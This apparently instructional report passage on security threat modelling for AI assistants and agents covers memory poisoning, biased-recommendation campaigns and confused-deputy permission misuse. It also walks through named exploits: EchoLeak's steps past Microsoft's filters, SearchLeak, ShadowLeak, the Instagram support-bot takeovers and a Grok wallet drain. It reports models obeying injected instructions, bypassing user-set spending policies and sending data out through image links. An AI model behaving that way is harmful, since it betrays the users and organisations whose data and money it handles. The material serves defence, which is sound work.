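Filtering the memory worked badly. The researchers had a model score each new entry for trustworthiness before saving it. GPT-4o-mini rejected all 23 entries it assessed, which kept the memory safe but made it useless. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 82 entries with the highest possible score, and 54 of them were malicious.

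*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and tracked the effects of memory poisoning for longer. The researchers added one malicious instruction to something the agent read during its first task, then gave the agent ordinary tasks, repeating the test with five memory systems. In runs that stayed within one field, such as banking, GPT-5.6-Luna carried out the attacker's aim in 8% to 21% of later tasks, depending on the memory system. After another model had reworded the instruction to suit each system, the range was 9% to 46%.

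Over longer runs of up to 60 tasks, the effect faded in four of the five systems. In the fifth, Letta, it was still about 15% after more than 30 tasks. The poison could also spread, because an agent that acted on it might save a record of what it had done. Anyone cleaning up would then have to find these copies as well as the original entry.

This attack was also weaker when the memory already held ordinary history. After about 50 harmless conversations, the poison affected between 0% and 5.3% of later tasks. The rate for Letta, previously the worst affected, fell to zero, so a test on an empty memory is a poor way to choose between products. The low rates are less reassuring over a long run. In the Memora system, the poison affected 5.3% of tasks but succeeded at least once in 45% of runs.

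The attack depends heavily on whether the later request resembles the poisoned entry. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) found that, when the poison concerned an agent's actions, closely related requests retrieved it 94% to 98% of the time and distant ones only 13% to 18%. The paper also tested 25 attacks that had already worked in its experiments by hand on the public versions of ChatGPT and Claude. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 cases. This confirms that commercial products were vulnerable, but it doesn't show how often an untested attack would succeed. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, found that agents were easier to exploit if they saved and retrieved memories more readily, and that existing defences against prompt injection did not cover these attacks.

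Reference documents carry a similar risk. The retailer's assistant has no memory, but it reads the policy notes, and anyone who took over a support worker's account could edit them. If an intruder changed the return period from 30 days to 300, the assistant would give every customer the wrong answer until somebody corrected the note. Staff who know the policy might notice, but customers who benefit from the mistake have no reason to report it. The retailer should record who changed each note and keep earlier versions, so that it can find and reverse bad edits.

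### Attempts to bias recommendations

Companies already try to influence what assistants recommend. Microsoft (2026) examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, written to plant a favourable entry in an assistant's memory. Many were attached to buttons offering to summarise a web page. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, instructing it to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source.

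All 31 were real businesses, in fields including health, finance and law, and one sold security products. Free software made the buttons easy to add to a website. A threat model that lists only criminals and hostile states would therefore leave out the people most likely to do this.

The figures count attempts. Microsoft notes that the results varied between assistants and over time, and that some of the behaviour no longer worked in its own Copilot. Users can often see and delete what an assistant has saved about them, but they would have to suspect something first. A company's security team is better placed to notice, because it can search email and chat for links that open an assistant with a prompt containing words such as "remember" or "trusted source".

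Other sellers target the material that assistants read. Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) describes Chinese agencies that publish promotional articles, invented reviews and advice from fictitious experts where assistants are likely to find them. An AI service recommended a smart bracelet that did not exist. To prove that a campaign has worked, an agency asks an assistant about the product before and after, and checks that the brand now appears with the intended description. Agencies continued the trade after a public exposé in March 2026, under names such as "source management". Their clients are often smaller brands, or makers of high-margin health products and cosmetics.

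The bracelet is stronger evidence than the agencies' own tests, which they have an interest in passing. It also shows that this kind of attack needs no hidden instruction. A seller on the retailer's site could post 50 false but ordinary-looking reviews, and the assistant might accurately summarize them as saying that customers love the product. Suppose 2,000 shoppers a week ask the assistant for advice, and the reviews persuade 3% of them to buy a product that earns the seller $20. The seller gains 2,000 × 0.03 × $20 = $1,200 a week. A filter for prompt injection would not flag these reviews, so the retailer has to look for signs of fake reviews, such as many new accounts praising the same seller.

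### Stopping the service

An attacker can also gain by making a model's output useless. In the gibberish experiment, anyone who knew the trigger and could get it into a prompt could ruin the answer. If the retailer's supplier had unknowingly trained on similar poisoned data, a competitor could put the trigger in a review of a popular product, and customers who asked about that product might get nonsense. They would complain quickly, so the attack would probably last hours, whereas a biased recommendation could last months.

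False alarms can have the same result without breaking anything. Suppose a bank's detector normally flags 200 payments a day and the staff can check 300. An attacker sends 1,000 small payments designed to look suspicious. The staff can check only 300 of the 1,200 alerts, so a real fraud has a 75% chance of waiting until the next day. Marshall and colleagues recommend limiting the alerts that a single source can generate, although an attacker with many accounts could get around this. Checking the largest payments first would help more, because the attacker would have to risk larger sums to fill the front of the queue.

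Attackers can also make a classifier shut out particular people. Marshall and colleagues describe trolls who misuse certain words until a moderation system learns to ban those words, and then blocks legitimate users whose names contain them. The system would appear to be working well because it is blocking more abuse than before. The blocked users are the ones who know it is making mistakes, so they need a way to reach a human without going through the same classifier.

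## Gains from the data and tools the model can reach

An attacker who can influence the retailer's assistant may care less about its answers than about its account, which has access to 40,000 customers' orders and can be used to issue refunds. The assistant reads what customers and reviewers write and may act on it, even though they don't have these permissions themselves.

### How a model lends out its permissions

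The misuse takes four steps:

1. The retailer gives the assistant's account permission to read every order.
2. Someone without that permission writes text that the model reads.
3. The model follows the text and requests a stranger's order.
4. The order system checks the account's credential, finds it valid and returns the record.

Every check passes, because the order system can verify which account made the request but not whose words led to it. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, compares the model to a type of Unix program that runs with high privileges even when an ordinary user starts it. Either can become a confused deputy, meaning a program tricked into misusing its privileges.

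The harmful request may also be identical to a legitimate one. As Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, point out, deleting a file is routine if the user asked for it and an attack if a web page did. They set four conditions for a secure action:

- The agent is pursuing a goal the user authorised.
- The action serves that goal.
- The instruction came from an authenticated source.
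- Information flows only where permissions allow.

The third condition is hard to check because software would have to identify which passage in the prompt caused the action. Neural networks don't provide this information, so any answer is an inference. Siu and colleagues define what a perfect check would have to establish but do not claim that anyone can build one.

Ordinary software can do much more about the fourth. If the retailer's application sent the signed-in customer's identity with each request, the order system could return only that customer's orders, even if the model requested others.

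### Willison's three conditions

An attacker needs three things to steal data through a model, according to Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*:

- An untrusted input is text that an attacker can write and the model reads.
- A sensitive store is data that the attacker wants and the model can read.
- An exit is a channel by which the data can leave.

Like David C, Willison thinks nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so the only dependable defence is to remove one of the three.

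Untrusted inputs can turn up in unexpected places, such as the description field of a bank transfer. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) report sending €0.02 to a customer of Bunq, a digital bank, with instructions in the description. When the customer asked the bank's assistant about recent transactions, the application fetched the description, and the assistant could deliver a convincing phishing message inside the bank's own app.

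Criminals have started to write text aimed at agents too. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency. In October 2026, another company, Sublime Security, saw fake invoices for about $88,000 sent to financial controllers. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) explains that the emails also contained instructions invisible to people but readable by an agent.

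Exits are even harder to list. Willison counts any tool that can request a web address, load an image or show the user a link, because the address itself can contain stolen data. Developers often respond by allowing only approved addresses, but an approved address can also be an exit. Willison has collected several examples:

- Anthropic's Claude Cowork could connect to Anthropic's own servers. Researchers showed that an attacker could make the agent upload a user's files there, into the attacker's account.
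- Salesforce's list of approved sites included a domain whose registration had expired. Researchers registered it and received customer data.
- Claude's web tool could open links on pages it had already visited. A researcher, Ayush Paul, built a site with a separate link for each letter and got Claude to spell out a user's name, home city and employer by following them. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following such links.

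Even so, Willison considers an assistant's ability to send data out easier to restrict than its access to private data or outside text, since an assistant that cannot read those is much less useful. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, limits outgoing web requests with fixed rules that do not depend on a model's judgement. OpenAI warns that injected text can still make an answer wrong, and its head of security, Dane Stuckey, says the mode is meant for people at higher risk because it removes some functions. Willison infers that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attacker.

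### EchoLeak: one email and no clicks

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into programs such as Outlook, Word and Teams. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found a flaw, which they called EchoLeak, that let an email make Copilot send out an organisation's data without anyone clicking on anything.

The attacker needed no access beyond the ability to email an employee. Only employees could use Copilot, so the attack depended on Copilot retrieving the email in response to an employee's question. Ravia, who worked on the research, explains that the team wrote a long email with sections on many workplace topics so that some part of it would match many different questions.

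Copilot could search whatever the employee could open, including the mailbox, stored files, internal sites and Teams chats. The attack could take anything the application put into the prompt, including earlier messages in the conversation.

An attacker could use an email containing instructions to extract internal data through Copilot. When an employee asked Copilot an ordinary question, it retrieved the email along with internal documents and followed the email's instructions. Its reply included an image whose web address contained the most sensitive information Copilot had found. The employee's browser automatically tried to load the image, and the request sent that information to the attacker's server.

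The attack had to get past several defences that Microsoft had in place. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public accounts, describes how it did so.

| Defence | How the attack got past it |
|---|---|
| A classifier that looked for injected instructions | The email read like a request to its human recipient and never mentioned AI |
| A filter that removed outside links from replies | The filter missed an alternative way of writing links and images |
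| A browser rule that allowed images only from approved sites | An approved Microsoft Teams service would fetch an outside address on request |
| References showing which documents Copilot had used | The email asked the reader not to mention it |

Microsoft tried to fix the flaw in April 2025 but found further problems in May, according to *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025). The fix took five months in all, which Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss considered very long. Microsoft made the final changes on its own servers, so customers did not have to do anything. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now removes the troublesome links and images from incoming outside content, and that organisations can keep it from using outside messages in some contexts. The first change makes one route for taking data out harder to use, and the second keeps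 untrusted input away from sensitive data.

Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers, so EchoLeak is evidence of what an attacker could have done, not of actual losses. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5. EchoLeak was not the first demonstration of data theft through prompt injection, since Willison lists cases in other products going back to April 2023. Ravia makes the narrower claim that earlier attacks either needed the user to point the assistant at a malicious source or could take only very limited data.

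The repair did not prevent similar attacks. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes another attack on Copilot, using a flaw Microsoft has since fixed. This time the instructions were in a link to Microsoft's own site, and the victim had to click it once. Copilot searched the victim's mailbox and again put the data into an image address. Microsoft's safeguard turned such images into harmless text, but only after Copilot had finished writing, and by then the browser had already requested the image. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, was on the approved list and fetched the attacker's address. Varonis therefore advises security teams to check their approved lists for any service that will fetch an address a visitor supplies.

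Attackers can also send data out by some routes that the customer cannot see. In the ShadowLeak attack, a hidden instruction in an email made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent search a user's Gmail account and visit a web address containing what it found. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so an organisation that monitored only its own computers might not have detected it. Researchers reported that the attack worked every time in their controlled tests.

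### When the harm is an action

Willison's conditions describe data theft, but an attacker who can make a tool act may not need to extract any data. At the end of May 2026, attackers took over well-known Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant for help. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that instructions circulating on Telegram showed how the assistant would add a new email address to an existing account during a password reset. After adding their own address, attackers could reset the password without access to the owner's email, as The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta’s own AI chatbot* explains.

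Some attackers put pro-Iranian images on the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior US Space Force official. According to The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot*, others took short usernames, which can sell for six-figure sums, and resold them on Telegram within minutes. The description of the method came largely from the hackers' own claims and videos, but the takeovers were public and Instagram said it had fixed the problem.

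In this attack, the assistant had permission to change any account's email address, and nothing outside the model checked that the person asking owned the account. The attacker did not need a hidden instruction or a poisoned document. A filter for prompt injection might have found nothing suspicious, because customers make the same request every day.

A theft earlier that month more closely resembles the example of the retailer's refund tool. An attacker on the social network X sent a message in Morse code to Grok, xAI's chatbot. The message led Grok and a second agent, Bankrbot, to transfer cryptocurrency worth $150,000 to $200,000 from a wallet linked to Grok, according to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026). BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* adds that the attacker had first sent the wallet a digital collectible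 that unlocked the tools for making transfers. About 80% of the money was later recovered. A map of this system would have needed to show both the agent's initial permissions and who could change them.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta had published a rule that covers harmful actions seven months before the Instagram takeovers. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a single session:

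- A: It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: It can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as an account or a bank balance. This property is the main addition to Willison's conditions, because it covers tools that do harm without sending data anywhere. If an agent needs all three properties, a person must approve its actions or the developer must find another reliable way to check them. According to the press reports, Meta's support assistant had all three, because it took messages from strangers, had access to other people's accounts and could change them.

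Meta gives an example of how to remove each property.

| Property removed | Agent | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| A | A coding agent that changes a company's internal systems | Filters everything it reads by author |
| B | A research agent that browses the web and fills in forms | Runs the browser in isolation, with no saved logins |
| C | A travel assistant that knows a customer's private details | Asks the customer to confirm each booking, and blocks web addresses the agent has made up |

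The rule also allows an agent to change its combination during a session. It could start by browsing the web without access to private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal files. Any hostile text it had picked up would still be in the prompt, but the agent could no longer send the files anywhere.

Critics object mainly to the reliance on human approval. Evoke Security (2025) argues that asking people to confirm actions shifts the burden to users, "which we know fails". An experiment Anthropic published in August 2026 supports this. According to Willison, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary permission request in sessions with 1,053 paid developers, and only 13.6% of them refused it. Anthropic used the result to promote an automatic alternative, and people may be less careful in a paid study than on their own systems. But even if developers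 refused three times as often in real work, most of the dangerous commands would go through.

An agent can also do damage while satisfying the rule. Suppose the retailer used an agent to read reviews and update public product descriptions. The rule would allow this because the agent would have properties A and C but no access to anything private. An attacker could still use a review to fill the shop's pages with false claims. A team might also take "sensitive" to mean only private data and overlook a tool that pays refunds.

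Saved memory is another gap in the rule, because poisoned text can return in a later session that appears to have no untrusted input. For the rule to work, the developer has to treat that memory as untrusted input (property A).

Meta acknowledges that users may approve things blindly, and that the rule does not replace other precautions such as limiting permissions. The rule also excludes results of injection that Meta considers less serious, such as misinformation in a reply. That would probably include the phishing message in the Bunq test, though the message could do serious harm to a person who believed it.

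### Counting the paths on the retailer's map

A team can use Willison's conditions to count the ways data could leave its system. Each path consists of one untrusted input, one sensitive store and one exit, so the number of paths is the number of inputs times the number of stores times the number of exits.

The retailer's assistant has two untrusted inputs (the chat and the product reviews), two sensitive stores (the order records and the policy notes) and one exit (the chat reply). This gives 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 paths:

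1. Chat, order records, chat reply
2. Chat, policy notes, chat reply
3. Reviews, order records, chat reply
4. Reviews, policy notes, chat reply

The team can now rule out any path whose exit the attacker cannot read. As in the earlier review attack, a chat reply reaches the attacker only if the attacker is the one chatting. This rules out the last two of the four paths. The first two already cover a reviewer who also opens a chat.

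Suppose the retailer also connects the assistant to the shared mailbox where customers send complaints. The mailbox is an untrusted input because anyone can write to it, a sensitive store because it contains private correspondence, and an exit because the assistant can send email from it. The count rises to 3 × 3 × 2 = 18.

The attacker can read outgoing email because the injected text can specify the recipient's address. Each cell in the table starts with three paths, one for each store, and shows how many remain after excluding the chat replies that the attacker would not see.

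| Exit | Attacker writes in the chat | Attacker writes a review | Attacker sends an email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat reply | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Outgoing email | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Twelve of the 18 paths remain. One new connection has multiplied the number of usable paths by six, and attackers can now use reviews to steal data, although the reviews themselves have not changed.

The team can also use the count to compare fixes. Suppose the mail system let the assistant reply only to the sender of the message it was answering. Outgoing email would then reach the attacker only when the attacker had sent that message. The second row would fall from 9 paths to 3, and the total from 12 to 6. The mail system, not the prompt, would have to enforce this rule, as with the refund limit.

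The team also has to check that it has found every exit. The original count assumes that the chat window shows only plain text. If it also loaded images from any website, the retailer would have the same kind of exit that EchoLeak used, and the attacker could read the data sent through it no matter who was chatting. The original map would then have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths, of which 6 would remain.

Paths to the refund tool are counted separately because an attacker can misuse it without an exit. Each untrusted input that can trigger the tool is one path, so the original map has two and the map with the mailbox has three.

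| Map | Data paths the attacker can use | Refund paths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| With the shared mailbox | 12 | 3 | 15 |

An attacker who cannot use a product review to steal data can still use one to steal money. Suppose an attacker has bought ten items for $50 each, and posts a review that instructs the assistant to refund those orders. When other customers ask about the product, the assistant might issue the refunds. The attacker keeps the goods and gets back $500 without seeing any of the assistant's replies, and each refund is within the $50 limit. The payment system could prevent this by refunding only orders that belong to the signed-in customer.

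These totals do not measure risk, because a path to 40,000 customers' orders matters more than a path to the policy notes, and some paths are much easier to use than others. The count is most useful for showing what a proposed connection would add before anyone builds it.

### How far to rely on the model's own resistance

Every attack path also depends on the model following the attacker's instructions. Designers disagree about how much to rely on a model that usually refuses.

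In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) compare the model to an untrusted user of a shared computer. They argue that the software around the model should act like the kernel, the core of an operating system, which decides what each user's programs may do. Under this design, a model could not gain access to a file by asking persuasively, just as a user cannot.

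Pirch and colleagues examined four popular open-source agents that run on users' own machines, including OpenClaw. All four agents put trusted and untrusted text into the same prompt. Their file access controls also ran at the same privilege level as the code that processed incoming text, so an attacker who compromised that code could bypass the controls. The researchers concluded that established methods from operating systems could fix many of the flaws, but that some of the agents' capabilities would remain insecure by design.

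Developers of leading models have reason to be more optimistic. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code in "auto mode", which blocks commands that appear dangerous instead of asking the user to approve each one. The testers used 72 prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models tested. In the experiment with the paid developers, auto mode would have blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the developers did.

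This is a strong result, especially compared with the attacks that worked every time on ChatGPT's research agent a year earlier. But the two tests used different products and methods, so we cannot tell from them how quickly resistance has improved. Willison wants more independent confirmation and doubts that auto mode could catch every attack, such as one that presents a malicious program as a normal step in project setup.

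A result of zero also does not mean the true rate is zero. If each attempt had an independent 0.4% chance of success, 720 attempts would still produce no successes about 6% of the time. The 720 attempts covered only 72 scenarios, an average of ten attempts each. If attempts on the same scenario tended to succeed or fail together, the test would provide little more information than 72 independent attempts, and even a 4% rate could produce no successes about 5% of the time.

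Low rates matter less when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.4% | 3.9% | 33% | 98% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |

Willison calls stopping 95% or even 99% of attacks a failing grade in application security. Ordinary reliability figures are based on the assumption that failures happen by chance, but an attacker looks for failures and repeats whatever works.

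The formula is approximate because attempts are only roughly independent. The same text may fail for the same reason each time, so the real chance of success could be lower than the formula gives, but it could be higher if the attacker learns from each failure. The retailer's reviews make repetition easy because the attacker posts once and every customer who asks about the product starts another attempt. With 2,000 of these customers a week and a success rate of 0.01%, the chance of at least one success is about 18% in the first week and almost 100% within a year.

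Other results from 2026 show why a team should not apply one product's success rate to another. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July, the month of the models Trajectory Labs tested, four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days. One of the targets was Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. In November, researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale found that nine of ten leading models bypassed user-set policies to lift spending caps, according to *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (PYMNTS, 2026). These findings do not contradict the result for Claude Code, since they concern other products and tasks.

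A sensible retailer would choose a resistant model and still set permissions as though an attack will succeed. Suppose 2,000 customers a week trigger a hostile review, and each success costs the retailer a $50 refund. At a success rate of 0.01%, the expected loss is 2,000 × 0.0001 × $50 = $10 a week. If an attacker found wording that worked half the time, and had enough orders to refund, the loss would be $50,000 a week. If the payment system limited the assistant's total refunds to $500 a day, the weekly loss would fall to $3,500.

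## Suppliers, credentials and hosting that widen the attack surface

The retailer can enforce refund limits and identity checks outside the model, but an attacker may not need to use the model, because other companies' products often hold credentials for the same data. The table lists six kinds of component that an attacker could use this way, with a question to ask about each.

| Component | What it holds | Whom a compromise reaches | Question to ask |
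|---|---|---|---|
| AI vendor connected to company accounts | Tokens for its customers' records | Every customer whose token it stores | What could a thief do in our systems with this vendor's token? |
| Gateway to several model suppliers | A key for each supplier, and often logs of requests | Every team and application that uses it | Could we replace every key in it today? |
| Software package | Access to whatever its computer can read | Everyone who installs the bad version | Which of our computers install new versions automatically? |
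| Downloaded model | Weights, and sometimes code | Anyone who loads the file | Can loading this file run a program? |
| Tool server | Permissions the agent's owner has given it | The agent's users and the services it connects to | What does the tool do that its description leaves out? |
| Open model server | Computing power, a model and perhaps tools | Its owner, and anyone whose data it processes | Can an outsider get an answer without logging in? |

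### One chat vendor with tokens for hundreds of companies

The clearest case involves Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft. Drift's customers connected it to other services they used, including Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. These connections used OAuth, a standard that gives a vendor access without the customer's password:

1. The customer approves the connection.
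2. Salesforce issues an access token, which lets Drift read data, and a refresh token, which lets Drift obtain new access tokens when old ones expire.
3. Drift stores both tokens.
4. Salesforce accepts requests from whoever presents a valid access token.

In August 2025, attackers stole both kinds of token from Salesloft. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. This figure does not show how many of them lost data or how much they lost.

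*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is an account by Google's investigators of thefts between 8 and 18 August. The thieves counted the accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases in a company's Salesforce records, exported large amounts of data, then searched it for Amazon cloud keys, passwords, and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. The investigators concluded that the thieves mainly wanted credentials.

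Support cases are a likely place to find credentials, because people with a technical problem sometimes paste a password or key into their message. One stolen Drift token could therefore lead to a break-in at a service that had no connection to Drift. The retailer's chats and complaints mailbox could contain credentials for the same reason.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August. Salesloft first indicated that the campaign had not affected customers who had no Salesforce connection. But on 28 August, Google confirmed that the thieves had also taken tokens for Drift Email and used them to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then told all Drift customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised, so customers who had checked only Salesforce also had to check everything else they had connected to Drift.

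The thieves exploited no flaw in Salesforce's core platform and didn't need to trick the chat agent, so even thorough testing of Drift for prompt injection would not have revealed this risk. They deleted their query jobs, but Salesforce's logs survived, so customers could still investigate. The retailer should check that no vendor's token can delete the logs of that vendor's activity.

### The intrusion into Anthropic's business systems

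Companies that develop AI also depend on other firms' software. In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had broken into Anthropic in under 12 hours. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the agents exploited flaws in business software Anthropic used. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that they reached systems including sales, human resources and IT.

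Cathedral and Anthropic disagree about how serious the intrusion was. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports Cathedral's claim that its agents reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said the researchers did not reach model weights, source code or conversations with Claude. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral says it followed research standards.

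Anthropic also said that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company closed off the access the same day, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), a summary of news coverage.

Both accounts could be accurate, since they describe much the same access and differ mainly over what it could have led to. If Anthropic is right about the weights, keeping them apart from business systems worked. But internal messages, like support cases, can contain credentials, so the harm depends partly on what those messages contained. Both companies also have a reason to present the facts in their own favour, since Cathedral gains publicity from a dramatic break-in and Anthropic wants to keep its customers' trust.

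For a threat model, the route matters more than the disputed severity. A map of only the model and its servers would not have shown that route.

### Gateways that collect keys

A gateway is a program that sits between a company's applications and several model suppliers. An application sends its request to the gateway, which chooses a model, adds the right supplier's key and records the cost. This can improve security, because developers no longer need their own copies of the keys and the company can set spending limits in one place. But an intruder who gets into the gateway may find every key. Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* identifies this concentration of credentials as the reason gateways are valuable targets.

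Microsoft described attackers looking for these secrets in November 2026. Cyber Security News reports one case in which intruders read database records belonging to LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway, and also looked for rival cryptocurrency miners on the machine. A security team that finds a mining program should therefore not assume the intruder wanted only computing power.

In another case, attackers targeted RAGFlow, a program for building assistants that look up documents. They added hidden code to the part that stores model settings. Whenever an administrator set up a supplier, the code could copy the new key, the supplier's address and the model's name. Replacing a stolen key is usually the first step after a theft, but here it would have given the attackers the new key too, unless the owner had first removed the hidden code or rebuilt the server.

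A gateway can also expose keys without being attacked. In March 2026, LiteLLM found that some custom safety filters caused its gateway to log whole requests, including keys in plain text. Administrators who could see spending logs could read the keys, as could anyone with access to the monitoring system that received the data. A company that uses a gateway should search its logs for keys and replace any it finds.

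### How two malicious LiteLLM releases spread

Attackers twice published malicious versions of LiteLLM in 2026, and thousands of companies installed software that stole their credentials.

The March attack began with Trivy, a scanner that developers use to find security flaws. Attackers had compromised Trivy and used it to obtain a token for publishing LiteLLM. On 24 March they uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public repository for Python packages. Datadog Security Labs reports that the same campaign had already spread through several other software projects, and that it reached telnyx, a package for telephone services, three days later. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that such campaigns continue because malware on developers' machines steals publishing tokens, which attackers use to poison more packages.

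Accounts differ on how long the versions were available. LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, say about 40 minutes, while PyPI gives 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figure fits the other evidence better:

- Programmers normally install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week, or about 1,500 to 2,000 times a minute.
- In 40 minutes, that would be at most about 80,000 installs of all versions.
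- PyPI recorded more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions alone.

Downloads were so high because 40% to 50% of installs requested the latest version, as automated systems often do every time they build or test a program. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) notes that the attack did not affect users of its Docker image, a packaged copy of the program with its parts fixed at known versions.

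Nobody estimated the damage until August, five months later, when CloudSEK put it at more than 2,500 organisations and about 434,000 build pipelines, the automated systems that assemble and test software. *Forty Minutes, Five Months, 2,500 Companies* (paddo, 2026) explains that CloudSEK's researchers reconstructed these figures from stolen data the attackers had left in public.

Pipelines outnumbered downloads by nearly four to one, so most pipelines cannot have made a separate download from PyPI. One download may have served many pipelines through a company's internal copy, or the stolen data may have described pipelines that never ran the malware. Ofonagoro (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, rightly says only that the releases "may have exposed" credentials at that many organisations.

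The October attack started with a mistake in May. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace it step by step:

1. On 27 May, somebody at LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the master key to an experimental platform for running agents.
2. Staff removed the file and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but never cancelled the master key.
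3. On 10 October, 136 days after the mistake, an attacker used it to enter the platform. There the attacker found a token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's account on GitHub, where the company keeps its code.
4. With the owner's powers, the attacker stole two engineers' tokens and looked for more credentials, mainly keys for running models.
5. On 21 October, the attacker redirected LiteLLM's release system to malicious code, started a release with one token and approved it with another.

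A release normally needed approval from a special account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed this rule the same week to publish fixes faster. Jensen and Wang acknowledge that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway.

The malicious version ran whenever Python started, even if the program in use did not use LiteLLM. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that it collected cloud credentials, passwords saved in browsers, tokens for AI coding tools and the suppliers' keys stored in the gateway's database. It was on PyPI for 1 hour and 44 minutes and in Docker images for about an hour longer.

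Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon logins to see which AI models they could run, as someone planning LLMjacking would. By 26 October, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach, so the number of victims is much less certain than the number of downloads.

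After the March theft, LiteLLM adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishers, which replace long-lasting publishing tokens with short-lived ones. This makes similar thefts much harder, but it could not prevent the October attack because the attacker controlled the system authorized to publish. The release also carried LiteLLM's genuine signature. A signature can confirm which system produced a program, but an attacker who controls that system can use it to sign malicious code.

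Users could have avoided both attacks by pinning each package to an exact version and checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if the file does. PyPI also recommends waiting a few days before installing new releases. A three-day delay would have prevented both attacks, since PyPI withdrew the malicious versions within hours. But the victims of React2Keys had waited too long to install a security fix, so a company that delays ordinary updates needs a way to install urgent ones sooner.

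Attackers can also give their own package a trusted name. Smith and Ingram describe a case from late 2022 in which someone uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to PyPI. Test versions of PyTorch, a common tool for building AI models, needed a component with the same name from a different source. The installer gave PyPI priority by default, so it downloaded the malicious package.

### Downloaded models and tool servers

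A downloaded model can also contain a program. Many developers save models in Python's pickle format, which can run code as soon as somebody opens the file. Smith and Ingram report that in early 2024 researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Other researchers were still finding them a year later.

Safer loading settings help only if they cover older files. Keras, another tool for building models, introduced a "safe mode" to block hidden code, but Keras still loaded files made with earlier versions using the older, vulnerable method. An attacker could bypass safe mode by supplying a file in the old format.

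Smith and Ingram advise users to check a model's signature or checksum, scan it for malicious code and try it on an isolated computer first. They also describe attacks in which harmful behaviour appears only after the user compresses the model to run on cheaper hardware. Users should test the compressed version as well as the original.

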